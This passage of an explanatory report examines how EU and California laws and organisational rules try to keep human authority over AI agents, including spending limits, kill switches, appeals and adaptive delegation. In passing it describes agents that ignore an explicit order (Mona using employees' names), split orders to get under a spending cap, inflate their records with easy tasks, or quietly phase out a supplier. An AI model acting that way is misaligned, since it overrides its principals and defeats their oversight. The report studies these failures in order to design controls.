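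## Which laws and organisational rules keep authority with people, and do they work?

Laws and company rules can help people keep control of AI agents, but only if the rules change who actually decides. A rule works if a person's judgment changes some of the decisions.

Three EU laws and one in California are meant to keep people involved in automated decisions. None is specifically about AI agents, but their definitions are broad enough to cover many agents.

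| Law | What it covers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Decisions about a person that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects | Has applied since 2018 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | "High-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | Postponed to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
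| EU Platform Work Directive | Work arranged through platforms such as delivery apps, including by self-employed people | Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 |

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a serious decision based solely on automated processing. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

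The word "solely" is a weakness, since an organisation could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". Guidance from EU data protection authorities therefore requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so token involvement doesn't count.

In a related case in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain a score it did not understand, and SCHUFA,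 which knew how the score was calculated, would have no duty to explain it.

The SCHUFA ruling comes close to writing the distinction between formal and real authority into law. By the same reasoning, an agent's shortlist might count as a decision if a recruiter advances everyone on it almost unread, though the ruling concerned credit scores and the court did not set a threshold for what counts as drawing "strongly" on one. The ruling also did not give loan officers more power. A bank could respond by letting them depart from the score, or by having them record extra reasons for refusals that the score still determines.

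Courts have also examined whether humans had a real say in automated decisions. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases of several drivers whose accounts it closed for alleged fraud. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, and ordered the company to give the drivers information about the decisions. The order made the decisions easier to challenge but did not itself restore the drivers' accounts.

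Fines have had a mixed effect. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million, partly for failing to give riders a proper way to contest automated decisions. The first fine evidently did not solve the problem, because in 2024 the authority fined the company €5 million in another case about its management of riders.

### Making oversight possible

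Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires employers and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties resemble the conditions for effective review discussed earlier, but they mostly concern the overseer's training and authority. An employer might give a well-trained recruiter the authority the law requires to reverse an agent's recommendations, but assign her so many to check each day that she has no time to use it.

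The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This check is more likely to change the outcome because the reviewers have to reach their own conclusions.

The act's high-risk rules exempt some AI that only prepares for a human decision, which might include a tool that converts résumés into a standard format. The rules still cover systems that profile people. Ranking applicants generally involves profiling, so most agents that draw up shortlists are covered.

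The Platform Work Directive goes further for the workers it covers, requiring a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The directive also protects staff who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for overriding them. If the allegations about naviHealth's 1% target are true, its care coordinators lacked that protection.

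A platform could still technically comply by paying someone to confirm account closures all day. But workers could challenge the written reasons, and the reviewer could refuse to confirm a closure with less fear. Useful evidence would include how often reviewers overturn the software's decisions and whether their employers then treat them differently. This will take time to collect because the deadline for national laws has not yet passed.

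### California's law on dismissal by AI

Under a California law, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output for the decision if it cannot corroborate that output or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the law more broadly, as a ban on employers relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

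The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data. The law covers public employers as well as companies. It exempts some work under federal aviation, defence and space rules, and a union contract can waive it if the contract protects workers from algorithmic management.

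The reviewer may use the same data as the system, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a faulty clock records a punctual worker as late 17 times and the system recommends dismissal. A reviewer who checks the clock's records will find the same 17 late arrivals and may approve the dismissal. She would discover the fault only if she asked the worker or a colleague, which the law allows but does not require.

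An earlier version of California's SB 947 would have required a human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to a committee analysis by the California Legislature. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers also removed workers' own right to sue and replaced a copy of 12 months of a worker's data with a description of it.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). He objected that it imposed notification requirements on businesses "using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The compromise costs employers less, but it leaves out decisions about shifts, pay and promotion, which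 software makes far more often than it recommends a dismissal.

The law would probably have changed little about the dismissal at Andon Market. People reviewed Luna's recommendation, so the lab did not rely solely on the agent, and the attendance record would have corroborated the worker's lateness. If the lab had relied primarily on Luna, the worker would have received a notice and a description of the data. The lab could also have argued that a staff member's leading question had determined the result.

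The rule on proof may do more to change employers' behaviour. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. However, the law does not define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* says litigation is likely to test the term.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation took five hours at $60 an hour, an employer would save money by skipping it unless the chance of a fine exceeded 60%. Lawsuits by public officials could cost employers much more, because courts may award punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Employees might also try to bring claims under a separate California law that lets them enforce the labour code themselves.

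### Written limits on agents

Organisations can also set their own limits on agents. The World Economic Forum has proposed an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a single record of the actions an agent may take in a particular use, the contexts and conditions in which it may take them, and who oversees it. Duet explains in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* that one agent can have different profiles for different work. Several agents that work together count as a single system, so a company can't widen an agent's permissions by dividing it into parts.

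Duet, who works for the Forum, attributes the failures of Mona and Luna partly to unclear boundaries and too little oversight. Clearer boundaries might have helped Luna keep to an attendance policy. But Mona used employees' names despite an explicit order not to, so a written ban needs software to enforce it, such as an email account that can send messages only under the agent's own name.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, suggests several such technical limits. For sensitive work, an agent would get access only when needed and lose it when the task ended. It might be allowed to read certain rows of a database but not change them. An agent that passed work to another could hand over only the permissions needed for that part of the task. These limits would apply even if nobody was paying attention, but they would allow or block a $300 order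 regardless of whether it was sensible.

A written profile can also differ from how an organisation works. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, proposes measuring this gap, partly by comparing the documented rules with logs of past decisions. Suppose department heads must approve payments above $500, but their assistants have done it for years. An agent that follows the rulebook will send requests to department heads who are not used to reading them. If the agent learns from the logs instead, it may treat the assistants' approval as enough. Shariff has not yet tested the measure, but a company could make the comparison before it introduces an agent.

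### Authority that depends on the record

A fixed limit may be too loose for a new agent and too tight for one that has performed well for a year. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes starting agents that have little track record with low transaction limits and compulsory oversight, and letting them earn more freedom. If an agent's record suddenly worsened or it behaved suspiciously, software would immediately withdraw its permissions and those of any agent it had delegated work to.

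An agent could inflate its record by taking mostly easy tasks. If it handled 1,000 routine orders with 99% accuracy and ten unusual contracts with 60% accuracy, its overall accuracy would be 98.6%. That figure would be little help in deciding whether the agent should negotiate contracts, so a company should grant authority separately for each kind of task.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, offers a mathematical version. An organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a process it has already validated:

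final decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × validated recommendation

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI's recommendation counts. If the AI recommends ordering 1,000 chairs, the older process recommends 600 and α is 0.25, the company orders 700. The weight changes with evidence about the AI's reliability and the risk involved. The AI's stated confidence has little effect on the weight by itself, so an agent could not gain authority merely by sounding sure.

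Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations. It scored highest when the AI was good, improving or fragile, while a simpler policy that quickly fell back on the validated process did better when the AI was consistently poor. The scoring favoured Dixon's policy because it measured the objective that the policy was designed to pursue. In a replay of historical market data, the policy was competitive as an investment method. No organisation took part in any of these tests.

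The formula also suits decisions about amounts better than yes-or-no decisions. A company can order 700 chairs as a compromise, but it has to either dismiss an employee or keep them. The company may also never learn how a rejected applicant or supplier would have performed, so the agent's record would omit some of its errors.

Narrowing an agent's authority also requires people who can still do the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests occasionally giving them tasks that an agent could do more efficiently, so that they keep their skills.

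### A purchasing agent with four safeguards

Suppose a furniture maker lets an agent buy its materials. The agent can place orders of up to $500 without approval. People must decide whether to take on a new supplier, drop an existing one or sign a contract longer than a year. The operations manager can stop the agent at any time, and a supplier that loses business can appeal to a company buyer who did not help configure the agent.

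The $500 spending limit controls the size of a single mistake, but the agent could still make most of the company's purchases. At an average of $300, 40 orders a day would come to $3 million over 250 working days. The agent could also split a $2,400 order for varnish into five orders of $480, without any intention to deceive, if it has learned that small orders go through faster. A monthly limit for each supplier would catch this. For larger orders, the $500 limit gives the manager real authority only if there are few enough for her to read.

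Dropping a supplier is a decision reserved for people, but the agent could send a timber merchant fewer orders each month until none were left, without anyone having decided to end the relationship. The company could prevent this by alerting a buyer whenever a supplier's orders fell by half. Choosing a new supplier is also reserved for people, but the agent might search 400 firms and present only three. The buyer could check whether the agent had left out good firms by looking at a few of the excluded ones, chosen at random.

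The operations manager may be on holiday when something goes wrong, so she needs a deputy who can also stop the agent. She may also hesitate to stop it if the factory has only two days' supply of glue and her bosses will blame her when production halts. A simple program that reorders essential materials would make stopping the agent less disruptive. The company should practise stopping the agent and check that this also stops any sub-agents that are still placing orders. Stopping the agent will not recall goods that a supplier has already sent.

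A supplier can't appeal unless it knows that an agent has reduced its orders, and the buyer who handles the appeal must be able to examine more than the agent's summary. For example, if the warehouse scans deliveries a day after they arrive, the agent will record punctual suppliers as late. A supplier's own delivery receipts would reveal the error. The buyer should then be able to correct the records for every supplier. Otherwise, the company will repeat the failure of Robodebt, where successful appeals did not change the rule.

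The law would add little here. Business purchasing is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals, so a timber company could not rely on it, though a self-employed carpenter might be able to if losing the work affected him seriously enough. Whether most suppliers could contest a decision would depend on what the furniture maker chose to offer.

### What people want to keep for themselves

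Rules also need to fit what people are willing to hand over to AI. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each participant considered nine of 45 hypothetical tasks and said how much of each they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

In 15% of answers, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average answer was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.96 for professional work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People rejected AI altogether in nearly a third of answers about mental health and emotional support. They were divided on personal finance, rejecting automation in 19% of answers and wanting full automation in 17%.

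Trust in the AI was most strongly associated with wanting more automation. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted somewhat less automation, and better technology would not remove that reason for keeping a task.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep control of important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final say. Far more asked for help or collaboration (66%) or for the AI to carry out the task (48%), and some asked for both. Participants were asked how the AI should do the task, so they may have wanted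 a veto without thinking to mention it. Many people seem to want to stay involved, but it is less clear how many want to approve each important step.

The participants knew more about AI than most people do, and they were imagining agents that worked for them. Someone who would let an agent book her flights might object to one that decided whether she kept her job. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shao and others of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary.

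### What the safeguards cost

Reviewing every decision takes time and can make results worse. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 claims and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each needs 167 hours. If she overrides 50 decisions but is right about only 15, she corrects 15 errors and adds 35, raising the total from 40 to 60.

She might do better to concentrate on appeals. Suppose 60 people appeal, including 25 of the 40 whose claims the agent got wrong. She spends an hour on each case, gets new evidence from the claimants, and corrects 20 errors while making three new ones. That leaves 23 errors after 60 hours. The advantage depends on the new evidence, because without it she would be second-guessing a more accurate agent.

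Appeals help only people who know about them and have the energy to complain. They also come after the decision, when a dismissed worker may already have missed a rent payment. An organisation could check a random sample of uncontested decisions and require review in advance where a mistake would be hard to undo. The delay from reviewing a $40 order of sandpaper in advance would probably do more harm than the mistakes it prevented.

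*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends compulsory minimum checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data, because competition discourages even worthwhile checks. It also warns that if thorough checking is expensive, poorer users could be unable to afford safety.

The reviewer may also take the blame for decisions she does not control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term from a 2019 paper by Elish. The recruiter with 400 recommendations to check would be in this position, and a law that required her signature could make it worse. An employer that wants her to take responsibility for the decisions should give her fewer to check. Otherwise, it should admit that the agent is deciding and accept the liability itself.
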